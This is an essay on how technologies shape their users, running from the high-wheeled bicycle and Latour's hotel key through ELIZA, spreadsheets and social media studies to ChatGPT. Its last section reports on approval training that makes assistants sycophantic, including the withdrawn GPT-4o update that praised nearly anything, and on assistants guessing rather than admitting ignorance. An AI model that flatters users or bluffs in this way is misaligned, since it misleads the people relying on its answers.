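Well-off young men liked the speed of the high-wheeled bicycle, and the risk of flying over the handlebars let them show off their nerve. Older men saw a machine that could kill them. Women risked the same fall in long skirts and faced disapproval as well, and they mostly had to make do with tricycles, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the case. Some people objected to cyclists altogether. Pinch and Bijker call these the relevant social groups, and they use the term interpretative flexibility for the way each group saw a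 different problem in the same machine. Makers responded with tricycles, smaller wheels and a version that women could ride side-saddle.

Then the variety shrank, a process Pinch and Bijker call closure. This can happen when a group comes to believe that its problem has gone away. One maker, for example, advertised a high-wheeler as almost absolutely safe, which it was not. Closure can also happen when a technology turns out to solve a different problem. John Dunlop introduced the air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists didn't regard as a problem, and they laughed at it. They accepted it as a way to go faster once riders with air tyres began to win races. Pinch and Bijker date the whole process from 1879 to 1898. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes the puzzle as how one of the various machines on offer came to be "the bicycle".

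Part of the answer is the chain. If the sprocket at the pedals has twice as many teeth as the one at the back wheel, each turn of the pedals turns the wheel twice, so a 75-centimetre wheel also covers 4.7 metres. Riders no longer had to choose between speed and safety. Social groups can explain why anybody wanted a low bicycle, but the gearing would have worked the same for all of them. Klein and Kleinman's version of the theory, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, allows for this. They say artefacts are "sufficiently underdetermined to allow for multiple possible designs", which leaves room for physics to rule out many others. Historians have also disputed the details. Nick Clayton, a bicycle specialist, complained in 2002 that the account relied on poor secondary sources, and Bijker and Pinch answered him in the same journal.

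Winner replied to the whole school in a 1993 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. A historian writing in the same discussion as Berry quotes its main charge, that these writers show "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technical choice". They explain only how one design beat the others. Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A researcher who lists the people who argued over a design will miss those who had no chance to argue and the options that powerful people kept from being considered.

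The tomato harvester illustrates both complaints. A study of how the hard tomato came about would include engineers, growers and canneries. It might leave out the pickers, because nobody consulted them, and it could end in the year the design settled, before most pickers lost their jobs. Social constructionists can answer that nothing stops them from adding the pickers or following the story further. That is true, but their method doesn't require them to. Nearly thirty years later Winner (2021), in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, was still complaining that scholars in his field describe innovations more often than they criticise the reasons for them.

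Winner thought that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, and that investment and habit then fix the early decisions in place. This is close to what his opponents Pinch and Bijker mean by closure.

### From a request to a lump of metal

The French sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour looked at what happens after closure, when the finished object reaches its users. In a chapter of a 1992 collection edited by Bijker and Law, Akrich compared designers to screenwriters, because designers imagine the users, their skills and their motives, and build those guesses into the object. An object's script is the behaviour that its designers expect and build in. Akrich called recovering the script from what users do "de-scription".

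One of her cases is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for use in Africa. They fixed the length of the wires and used non-standard plugs to stop people from tampering with it. As a result, local electricians couldn't lengthen the wires to suit larger rooms or fit ordinary parts. In another solar scheme she studied, a control box cut off the current to protect the battery, often in the evening while the household was using electricity. Customers complained to the electrician, who wired a bypass around the box.

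Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) uses much humbler examples. It opens with a car that flashes a red light, sounds an alarm and won't start until he buckles his seat belt. He is so irritated that he gets a mechanic to disconnect the sensor.

The essay's main example is a door in Paris whose automatic closer broke down one freezing February. Somebody put up a note saying that the groom, as the French call the device, was on strike. Latour uses the note to show what the closer had been doing. A building's door needs to stay shut in winter, but people forget to close it. The owner can put up a sign, pay a porter or fit a spring. A strong spring shuts the door every time, but it also makes the door heavy to push. Latour says such doors therefore discriminate against small children, old people and anyone carrying parcels, who is often a manual worker.

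Latour's hotel key shows the steps most clearly. A manager wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out. He asks them to, and a few do. He puts up a notice, and a few more do. Then he fastens a heavy weight to each key. Guests now hand it in because they don't want it dragging at their pockets, including guests who never read the notice and don't care about the manager's problem. Brey (2005) lists the key with seat belts and Winner's nuclear plants among the objects that push people towards certain behaviour. Latour presented the key as an illustration and did not count real guests. A determined guest can still take the key off its ring. Most hotels have since dropped the weights, because a plastic card costs almost nothing to replace.

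The United States required new cars of the 1974 model year to have a seat-belt interlock like the one that annoyed Latour. The injury researcher Leon Robertson had observers look into cars on the road, and they found that roughly six in ten drivers of cars with the interlock were wearing belts, against about three in ten in slightly older cars that had only a buzzer and a light. That is a large effect for one switch, but some four in ten had got round it or had never had a working one. So many drivers complained that by the end of 1974 Congress had barred the government from requiring interlocks.

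Users sometimes add objects of their own. CASTAC's *Speed-Bump, Meet Knee Defender* proposes one as a teaching example, because its author, an anthropologist, worries that students will find door closers too obvious. The Knee Defender is a pair of plastic clips that an airline passenger can fit to the tray table to stop the seat in front from reclining. The resulting dispute is between the two passengers and does not involve the airline, which put the rows so close together.

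### What an object offers, and to whom

A script starts from the designer's intentions, whereas the American psychologist James Gibson's earlier concept of affordance starts from the user's body and doesn't require a designer. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he defined an affordance as what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult, but it is an obstacle to a toddler because it reaches the toddler's chest. Affordances, in Gibson's sense, are real features of the world that exist whether or not anybody notices them, but they always depend on both the object and the animal.

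Affordances can be measured. In a 1984 study, the psychologist William Warren showed short and tall men pictures of stairs with steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb without using their hands. The limit was higher in centimetres for the tall men, but for both groups it was about 0.88 of leg length.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" to designers in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988). Its meaning shifted because he was interested in what people think they can do with a thing. A flat plate on a door suggests pushing and a handle suggests pulling, so almost everyone will pull a door that has a handle but only opens by pushing. That door affords pushing by Gibson's definition, but Norman's concern was that people can't see that it does. He later complained that designers were using the word for any visible cue, and proposed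 "signifier" for the cue itself. Both senses are useful, since a hidden door affords escape from a fire in Gibson's sense but doesn't help anyone who can't find it.

In 2001 the sociologist Ian Hutchby applied the idea of affordances to the debate over social construction. Some of his colleagues, among them Woolgar and Keith Grint, treated technologies as texts that readers can interpret in many ways. Hutchby accepted that interpretations differ but argued that objects limit them. He held that affordances frame what people can do with a thing without determining what they will do. A telephone lets two people talk when they are far apart, and they can use it for gossip, business or threats, but no interpretation will let them shake hands. This is a sensible middle position, but it is loose because it doesn't distinguish a slightly heavy door from a locked one.

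### A supermarket trolley

The sociologist Jenny Davis supplied those distinctions in *How Artifacts Afford* (2020). She asks how strongly an object affords something, for whom and under what circumstances, rather than whether it does. Her six verbs are metaphors, because in her account objects have effects but only people have agency. "Request" and "demand" describe pressure that comes from the design. "Encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how the design responds to something the user already wants to do, and "allow" fits both situations. A supermarket trolley with a coin lock illustrates all six.

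| Verb | Meaning | The trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design prompts an action that the user can easily skip | A notice on the handle about bringing it back |
| Demand | The user can't go on without doing it | A coin in the lock before the chain comes loose |
| Encourage | The design makes an action easy or attractive | Buying more than one person could carry |
| Discourage | The action is possible but awkward | Taking the trolley up a flight of steps |
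| Refuse | The design rules the action out | Leaving the car park, if the wheels lock at the edge |
| Allow | The action is open, with no push either way | Leaning on the handle for support |

None of these entries holds for everybody. For somebody without a coin, for instance, the lock's demand amounts to a refusal. Davis names three conditions that change the entries: perception, dexterity, and social standing, which she calls cultural and institutional legitimacy. A foreign visitor may tug at the chain because he doesn't know that the lock takes a coin, and a person in a wheelchair can hardly steer an ordinary trolley. A woman who pushes her shopping two streets to her car will probably get away with it, while a homeless man who keeps his blankets in the same model of trolley can expect a visit from the police.

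The shopping trolley's early history shows how social standing alone can affect whether people use an object. Sylvan Goldman, who owned supermarkets in Oklahoma, introduced the trolley in 1937 after noticing that people stopped shopping when their baskets grew heavy. By his own later account, customers avoided it at first. Young men thought it would make them look weak, and women said they had pushed enough prams. He hired people of various ages to push trolleys around the shop, and the real customers joined in. If he remembered correctly, customers took up the same trolley they had avoided because pushing one had become respectable.

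Davis's scheme provides a vocabulary for describing objects but makes no predictions. Two observers could easily disagree about whether a heavy door discourages or refuses entry, and the scheme has no scale to settle it. It does, usefully, make them specify which user they have in mind. The same words can describe software, including chat assistants, though its makers can change overnight what it encourages.

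### Several uses, each of them stable

The American philosopher Don Ihde called technologies multistable, meaning that the same kind of object can settle into several uses, each of which makes sense to its users. He warned against treating one use as the true one and the rest as deviations. His favourite example was the bow. English archers stood on foot and drew a bow about as tall as themselves, while Mongol archers shot a short, curved one from horseback at speed. Both bows work on the same principle, but each went with its own training, posture and way of fighting. Ihde also warned against taking the inventor's purpose as a guide to how an object will be used, since some early typewriters were meant for blind people.

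The car was multistable for a while. In 1996 the historians Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch described how American farmers in the early twentieth century jacked up a back wheel of their Model T Fords, ran a belt round it and used the engine to drive washing machines, saws and corn shellers. Car manufacturers had mixed feelings about this, while other firms sold kits for it. The cars could still power these machines in the 1950s, but by then the practice had largely died out because tractors and mains electricity made the work easier.

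The farmers' example suggests an exact definition of "preferred use". For a group of users in a particular place and time, an object's preferred use is the option that comes out best when its benefits are weighed against the money, time, effort and social disapproval it involves. The options include everything they could do with the object and their other ways of getting the same results. By this definition, it is incomplete to say that the high-wheeled bicycle favoured racing, because it did so for young men with money, while for most women of the 1870s the best option was not to ride it.

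The preferred use can differ from the designer's script, as it did for Akrich's customers once the electrician had wired around the box. It can also differ from what most people do, because people may choose a harder use out of habit or principle. An object can have two preferred uses if they are about equally easy, or a different one for each group of users.

Researchers can also test a claim about preferred use by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the fare to Jones Beach had dropped to ten cents while the bridges stayed at the same height. If the families from Coney Island had started coming, that would show the fare had been steering them. If the state had raised the bridges and kept the fare, and nobody new had come, that would also suggest the fare had been steering them.

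A test like this can show what an object makes easy for its users, but it can't detect an imposed transformation. The preferred use of a tomato harvester is to clear a large field quickly. A researcher could study one harvester in one field for years without learning that 3,400 growers were about to give up tomatoes.

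## Computers and social media before 2022

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was one of the first to argue that computers are not neutral tools, after watching what people did with a program he had written. A computer can seem neutral because it runs whatever program somebody writes for it, apparently leaving its users freer than the tomato growers, whose harvester did only one job.

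### Confiding in ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966 to study how people and machines might converse in ordinary English. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains that the program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence and applies a rule for that word. If someone types "I am worried about my exams", the program can pick out "I am", change "my" to "your" in the words that follow, and print "How long have you been worried about your exams?" If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

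The program could run different scripts, and the famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can know nothing about a subject without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

The University of St Andrews' lecture notes *Joseph Weizenbaum* list three reactions to his program ELIZA that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with it, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum writes that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and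 his colleagues, who had written a similar program, thought that one computer might eventually handle several hundred patients an hour.

This story, like the one about the Long Island bridges, has changed as people retold it. In a version by the programmer Richard Wallace, which Seton Hill University reproduces, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read her conversations. In Weizenbaum's book, the complaint about privacy comes from a separate incident, in which he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight and people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

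ELIZA's preferred use therefore differed from its stated purpose. Confiding in a friend risks embarrassment or gossip, and typing to a program in an empty room seems to risk neither, which would explain why people wanted privacy from Weizenbaum. His secretary knew she was talking to a program, so reminding her would have made no difference. But he was reporting what he saw around MIT and didn't count how many people reacted this way. DOCTOR also asked the questions a therapist asks, and people might not have confided in the same program if its script had been about train timetables.

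### Computers that kept things as they were

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) described the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Bruce Buchanan, who worked on artificial intelligence at Stanford, thought that even readers who weren't alarmed by the book could use it to sharpen their moral criteria. Weizenbaum considered it irrelevant whether a computer could do a judge's or a therapist's job, because he thought such work needed a kind of understanding that comes from living a human life.

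The book also makes a historical argument, which is more unusual. Weizenbaum agreed with the common view that computers had arrived just in time to cope with the growing paperwork of the post-war United States. In a passage that the blog post *computer power conserves power* (2021) reproduces, he argues that the computer "was used to conserve America's social and political institutions". Large organisations were under great pressure to change, and computers let them carry on without handing decisions down to smaller units that knew more about local conditions.

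Before he came to MIT, Weizenbaum designed the first computerised banking system. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for the university's newspaper (ben-Aaron, 1985), he said that computers had changed banking only superficially. By the 1950s Americans were writing more cheques every year. He argued that without computers banks might have had to decentralise or reorganise by region, but that buying them let banks stay much as they were.

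Innis, McLuhan and Eisenstein looked for what a medium had changed, whereas Weizenbaum's claim is about changes that never happened, which are much harder to find. Banks without computers might have broken into regional firms, but they might also have hired more clerks or charged people more for writing cheques. A test would need two similar banking systems under the same pressure, only one of which could buy computers. Without that comparison, his argument is a reasonable guess by someone who was there.

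### The spreadsheet

Weizenbaum was writing about machines that filled a room and belonged to a central department. By the time of his interview, office workers were buying their own computers, often just to run spreadsheets. Dan Bricklin had the idea for the electronic spreadsheet in 1978 at Harvard Business School, where he had to work out by hand what would happen to a company's accounts after a merger. If one monthly expense changed, he had to recalculate every total that depended on it. He and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers, in 1979.

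Each spreadsheet cell holds either a number or a formula that refers to other cells, so when the user changes a number, the program updates everything that depends on it. *Bringing Design to Software*, a collection on software design, calls this "a new kind of affordance". Bricklin told Quartz, in *Dan Bricklin invented the spreadsheet—but don't hold that against him*, that he was competing with calculations on the back of an envelope. People would not use a spreadsheet if typing in the figures took longer than doing the sum by hand.

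Five years later, the journalist Steven Levy described the results in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (1984). He interviewed Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, whose clients would ask what happened if the interest rate was 18 per cent instead of 15. Answering on paper could take twenty hours, but with a spreadsheet it took fifteen minutes. No client would have asked five such questions when the answers took a hundred hours, but now they took an hour and a quarter. The spreadsheet encouraged users to ask "what if" repeatedly, about anything they could put a number on.

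Many important things don't fit into spreadsheet cells. Levy retells the story of Maxwell, a restaurant owner who ran fifteen scenarios to decide whether to renovate. Even the best would have earned him little more than closing the restaurant and putting his money in a fund. The model had no row for his love of the work. He gave up the renovation but kept the restaurant. Levy thought an executive at a large company would risk his career by ignoring such a clear result.

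Maxwell could ignore the figures because he answered to nobody. In larger organisations, people began to expect figures from each other. Frankston told Levy that people who would once have guessed "feel obligated to run the numbers". He described two people negotiating in front of a spreadsheet. If one says that the numbers support him, the other can't very well reply that something is wrong but he can't say what. This is an imposed transformation, since it reaches people who prefer to rely on experience and have never opened a spreadsheet. Dick York, a property investor, had a lease that gave his landlord a share of his profits as well as rent. He used a spreadsheet to find a point at which accepting a higher rent would reduce the total he owed, which his landlord, who had no spreadsheet, didn't know.

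Spreadsheets also made some assumptions harder to see. In Levy's example, a company wants to raise the price of its widgets by 5 per cent. If sales then fall by 6 per cent, revenue drops by about 1 per cent (1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987). An employee who wants to impress investors can assume a fall of only 1 per cent, so that projected revenue rises by about 4 per cent (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.04). Both versions look equally authoritative in print because the page shows the results without the formulas. One venture capital firm assumed that everyone did this and built a second model to correct for it.

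Levy's evidence is limited. He talked mostly to people who sold spreadsheets or loved them, and had no figures on how companies made decisions before and after spreadsheets. His best example of a fudged model, the Reagan administration's 1981 budget forecast, came from a mainframe, so the habit of fudging models is older than VisiCalc. He also attributes the line "We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us" to McLuhan, but it comes from a 1967 article about McLuhan by John Culkin. Still, he described a clear mechanism, in which easy recalculation leads people to demand figures, and this depends very little on what any particular spreadsheet contains.

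He also reported the opposite of what Weizenbaum had seen. At Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, the chief financial officer couldn't get the information he wanted from his own experts, so he took an Apple home for the weekend, worked it out himself and showed them on Monday. Junior analysts elsewhere were producing fifty-page reports without help from the data-processing department. Mainframes had helped the centre keep control, but personal computers were loosening it. The computer's effect on hierarchy therefore varied, depending partly on who could afford a machine.

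### Remembering what the computer will keep

Search engines revived King Thamus's complaint about writing. In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published experiments in *Science* on how being able to look things up affects memory. In one, students typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told half the students that the computer would save what they typed and half that it would erase it. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. Asking students to remember the statements made much less difference.

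In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names like FACTS and DATA. The students recalled the folders better than the statements, and the researchers concluded that people remember where to find information more than the information itself. But the comparison favored the folders, because students could guess the right folder about one time in six but could not guess a statement.

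In 2018, a project led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Eight failed to replicate, including one of Sparrow's. In her experiment, students answered hard questions and then named the colour in which various words appeared. They were slower when the word was something like "Google", which Sparrow took as a sign that difficult questions make people think of computers. Camerer's team found no such delay. The project didn't repeat the memory experiment from the same paper, although people often cite the failed replication as the end of the "Google effect".

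Later work supports a narrower version of the memory result. In 2021 Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remember saved information less well if they have reason to trust that the computer will save it. In 2015 Storm and Sean Stone had shown that saving one list of words before studying another helps people remember the second list. People seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to find again, and so have more left for what they study next. However, these experiments last about an hour and use word lists and trivia, so they can't show whether a lifetime of searching weakens memory in general.

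### Facebook arrives on campus

The spread of Facebook gave researchers a natural experiment much like the spread of television. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted other American colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared the change in students' answers at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that did not have it yet, as in the example of Town A and Town B.

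Students' mental health got worse where Facebook arrived, by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms and diagnoses. That is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job on mental health, and would mean an increase from 25 to 27 per cent in the share of students with depression on a standard scale. Students were also more likely to say that poor mental health had affected their academic work.

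Mental health might already have been worsening at the colleges that got Facebook early. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed for different trends among groups of colleges, and also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. The effect was worse with longer exposure, at least over the two and a half years they could observe.

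They think the cause was comparison with other students. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus, were poorer or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so were more likely to see parties they hadn't been invited to. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time. Meyrowitz had expected television to make groups more alike by showing them each other's private lives. On Facebook, a similar view seems to have made some students feel worse about their own lives.

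Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under assumptions they call relatively strong. This is the study's most quoted figure and its least secure. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so the students surveyed were using something closer to a directory with photographs than to the later product.

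### Quitting alone

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for about a hundred dollars, and paid a randomly chosen group to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, and those who left reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

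*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects from a much larger experiment. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 US presidential election. Of about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, some stayed off the platform for six weeks and a control group stayed off for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, but the Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. For comparison, Republicans in the sample were 0.48 standard deviations happier than Democrats.

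The 2020 study had relied on what people said they did on their phones, but this time the researchers could see what they did. Most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps, whereas early television took time from play and sleep. The experiment therefore measured the difference between Instagram and whatever replaced it, which is a much narrower question than how smartphones affect people.

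Pooled results point the same way. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined randomised trials and found a small benefit that varied a good deal between studies. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 participants and reached the conclusion in its title. Most such trials took place in the United States and Western Europe, but NYU's CSMaP has announced a global trial in *Deactivation Experiment*, after pilots in three countries. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the deactivation method to AI.

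Critics of the idea that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health often cite these small effects. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that the trials measure what happens when adults stop for a few weeks after years of use, whereas the worry is about teenagers who start young and continue. More importantly, a person who quits still lives among people who haven't. Her friends may still arrange parties on Instagram, a classmate can show her a cruel post, and other people's low mood may still affect hers. Felton takes no position on how much harm social media does, but argues that such a trial could find almost no effect even if mass adoption had done a great deal of harm.

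The college study comes closer to what Felton wants, because Facebook reached a whole campus at once and the survey included students who never joined. Its estimate, 0.085, is about the same size as the 0.09 from the 2020 experiment, which might suggest that the effects on bystanders are small. But the college study measured symptoms of mental illness among all students, while the 2020 experiment measured the well-being of adults who used Facebook heavily, so the match may be a coincidence. Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, to go without.

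### Leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than a thousand American students three questions about TikTok or Instagram. Their experiment measured the difference between quitting alone and quitting together in dollars. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, and the dollar figures here are the most recent, from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

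The researchers first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To get honest answers, they had a computer draw an offer at random. A student whose stated minimum was below the offer could receive the full offer, and one whose minimum was above it got nothing. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate. A student who would accept $50 but says $80 gets nothing if the computer draws $60.

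Next, they asked how much she would need if they had also asked the other participating students at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked her to choose whether all the participants, including her, would leave the platform for four weeks or all would stay. Students who wanted everyone to leave then said how much money they would give up to make it happen, and the others said how much they would need to agree to it.

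| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The drop from the first row to the second reflects the ordinary network effect, in which a platform is worth less to users when fewer of their friends are on it. The third row is more surprising, because the average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app but would have paid $24 to get rid of it for everyone, including themselves.

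These answers are consistent. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a user. If she would pay $24 to get there, her current situation, in which everyone uses TikTok, is worth −$24 to her. She would also need $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. She can't decide for anyone else, so her only choices are −$24 and −$79, and she is right to keep the app. The same calculation for Instagram puts being the only one without it at −$53.

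Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. People can fall into it without being foolish, addicted or badly informed. Economists usually treat people's choice of a product as evidence that its existence makes them better off, and the first question measures that choice. As a defender of the neutral-tool view would expect, about 90 per cent of users put a positive value on their accounts. The third question measures the imposed transformation in money. By that measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. Non-users were affected too, and 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something for everyone else to stop.

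Drivers who miss the shops in the town centre are caught in much the same way, but the research on students includes a measurement from the people who made the choices. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they stayed.

The result could also mean that students dislike technology companies in general, or enjoy the idea of taking away other people's phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, and students wanted to keep those for everyone. That rules out a general dislike of apps, but few people disapprove of others using maps, so some of the $24 could still reflect disapproval of how other students spend their evenings. Some users may also have wanted to pay to be locked out alone, as help with self-control,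 but the first question couldn't record that. Bursztyn and colleagues recalculated on the extreme assumption that everyone who asked for no money would have paid $210 to be locked out. The average value of an account stayed positive, at $45 for TikTok and $18 for Instagram.

A harder problem is that the answers are not entirely consistent. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, although the choices of 60 per cent implied it. Perhaps users would enjoy four weeks without TikTok on campus but would not want it gone for good. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said yes, more than their choices implied. The case for a trap is also weaker for Instagram, where the average loss was only $6 and slightly more than half of users gained from the platform.

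The sample was also selective. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would share their account names, which the researchers needed to check that they had left. The campus-wide break required recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram version put the chance of that at 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to leave, so these doubts probably made the estimates smaller. All the participants were college students, and older people may care less about missing out.

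In pilots that the UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) describes, 13- to 17-year-olds whose social media apps were removed lost contact with their friends, as these figures would suggest, and lost more of it than those under a night-time curfew. They also spent more time with people in person. Some of the economists behind the student experiment have founded a company, Nomo, which organises breaks that people take together.

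Products that aren't media can also create a trap of this kind. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, and 44 per cent would have preferred a world without those brands. But social media companies can deepen the trap in ways that a watchmaker can't, because they control what people without an account can see. TikTok hides the comments on its videos from them, and X blocks full threads. These restrictions do nothing for existing users, but they make it a little harder to stay off the platforms.

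## Generative AI since 2022: tool, medium, environment or agent

Students stayed on TikTok partly because their friends did. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people didn't need their friends to use it too, because it was as useful to its first user as to its hundred-millionth. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counts 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the figure at more than a billion.

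A social media feed passes on what other people have posted, whereas a chat assistant composes a new reply for each user. Writers disagree about whether that makes it a tool, a medium, an environment or an agent. The choice of word matters because it usually comes with a view on whether a sensible person can use the assistant safely.

### Training on text, then on approval

A language model is first trained to predict the next word. Given the words "She posted the letter at the post", it assigns every possible next word a probability, high for "office" and close to zero for "giraffe". Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. The resulting model is not very good at conversation. It may respond to a question with several more questions, because questions often come in lists in ordinary text.

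The developers then train the model to produce replies that people consider good. They show it ideal answers. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a separate grading model to predict which one people will prefer, and adjust the assistant until the grading model scores its replies highly. Where a question has a known solution, as in much of mathematics, a program can check the answer without relying on people's preferences.

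Training an assistant on people's approval can teach it to flatter. Suppose a hundred raters compare two replies to a weak business plan, and sixty prefer the flattering one to the frank one. Under the usual method, the grading model will learn to score the flattering reply about 0.4 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Training then pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring reply every time, so it can end up flattering nearly everybody, including people like the forty who preferred frankness.

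*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this tilt in real comparison data, where replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it praised almost anything people typed. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

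### The empty box

Jenny Davis's six verbs, from "request" to "refuse", fit ChatGPT. It opens with an empty box and demands only that the user type or say something. Since April 2024 it hasn't demanded an account. Its replies often end by offering to do more, which is a request. The empty box encourages any question, because it doesn't show the limits of what the model can do well. ChatGPT allows users to ask for harsh criticism, though they have to think of that themselves. It discourages checking, because users have to leave the conversation to look for a source. It refuses some things, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, because its developers trained it to.

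As with the supermarket trolley, the answers depend on who is asking. A lawyer saves her client money by having ChatGPT draft a letter, but a student who has it draft an essay may face a disciplinary hearing.

Chat assistants nearly always give an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces some of this to developers' tests, which typically give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about one time in 365, which scores better than always answering "I don't know". Asking a colleague carries a small risk of embarrassment, and the colleague may be busy. Asking an assistant avoids both problems, so it can be easier even when the colleague would have given a better answer. Most people, most of the time, prefer to ask a chat assistant something and accept the first reply.

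An episode in 2025 showed how much the design of an interface affects what people use. OpenAI's "thinking" models work through a problem before replying and do better on hard questions, but users had to pick them from a menu. Almost a year after their release, less than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use this kind of reasoning. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, soon reported that daily use of thinking models among people on the free plan had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Some of the rise may have been curiosity about a new release.

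### What people do with it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" to collect feedback. By 2025, in *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company described access to AI as close to a basic right that lets people unlock their potential. Almost any use seems to fit so broad a purpose, so the usage figures are more informative than the statement.

Chatterji and colleagues, all but one of them affiliated with OpenAI, used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so that no researcher read them.

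| Messages a day (millions) | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 | 716 |
| Outside work | 238 | 1,911 |

Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled, but other messages grew eightfold and made up 73 per cent of the total. The shift came mainly from existing users changing what they did, rather than from new users with different interests. Users asked for tutoring or teaching in about a tenth of all messages. They asked for information or advice in around 49 per cent, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40 per cent, and in 11 per cent only expressed a thought or feeling. Two-thirds of writing messages were requests to change text the user had supplied.

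Only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. A much-quoted ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but he compiled it from online posts, where people tend to write about things that surprised them. Still, 1.9 per cent is about 50 million messages a day, so many people are confiding in a chatbot, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA.

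Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of ChatGPT use on personal accounts continued to fall steadily through December 2025. It points out that personal conversations suit OpenAI's new advertising business. OpenAI notes in *Signals individual data* (updated October 2026) that the figures probably understate business use because they leave out company accounts and its programming agent, Codex.

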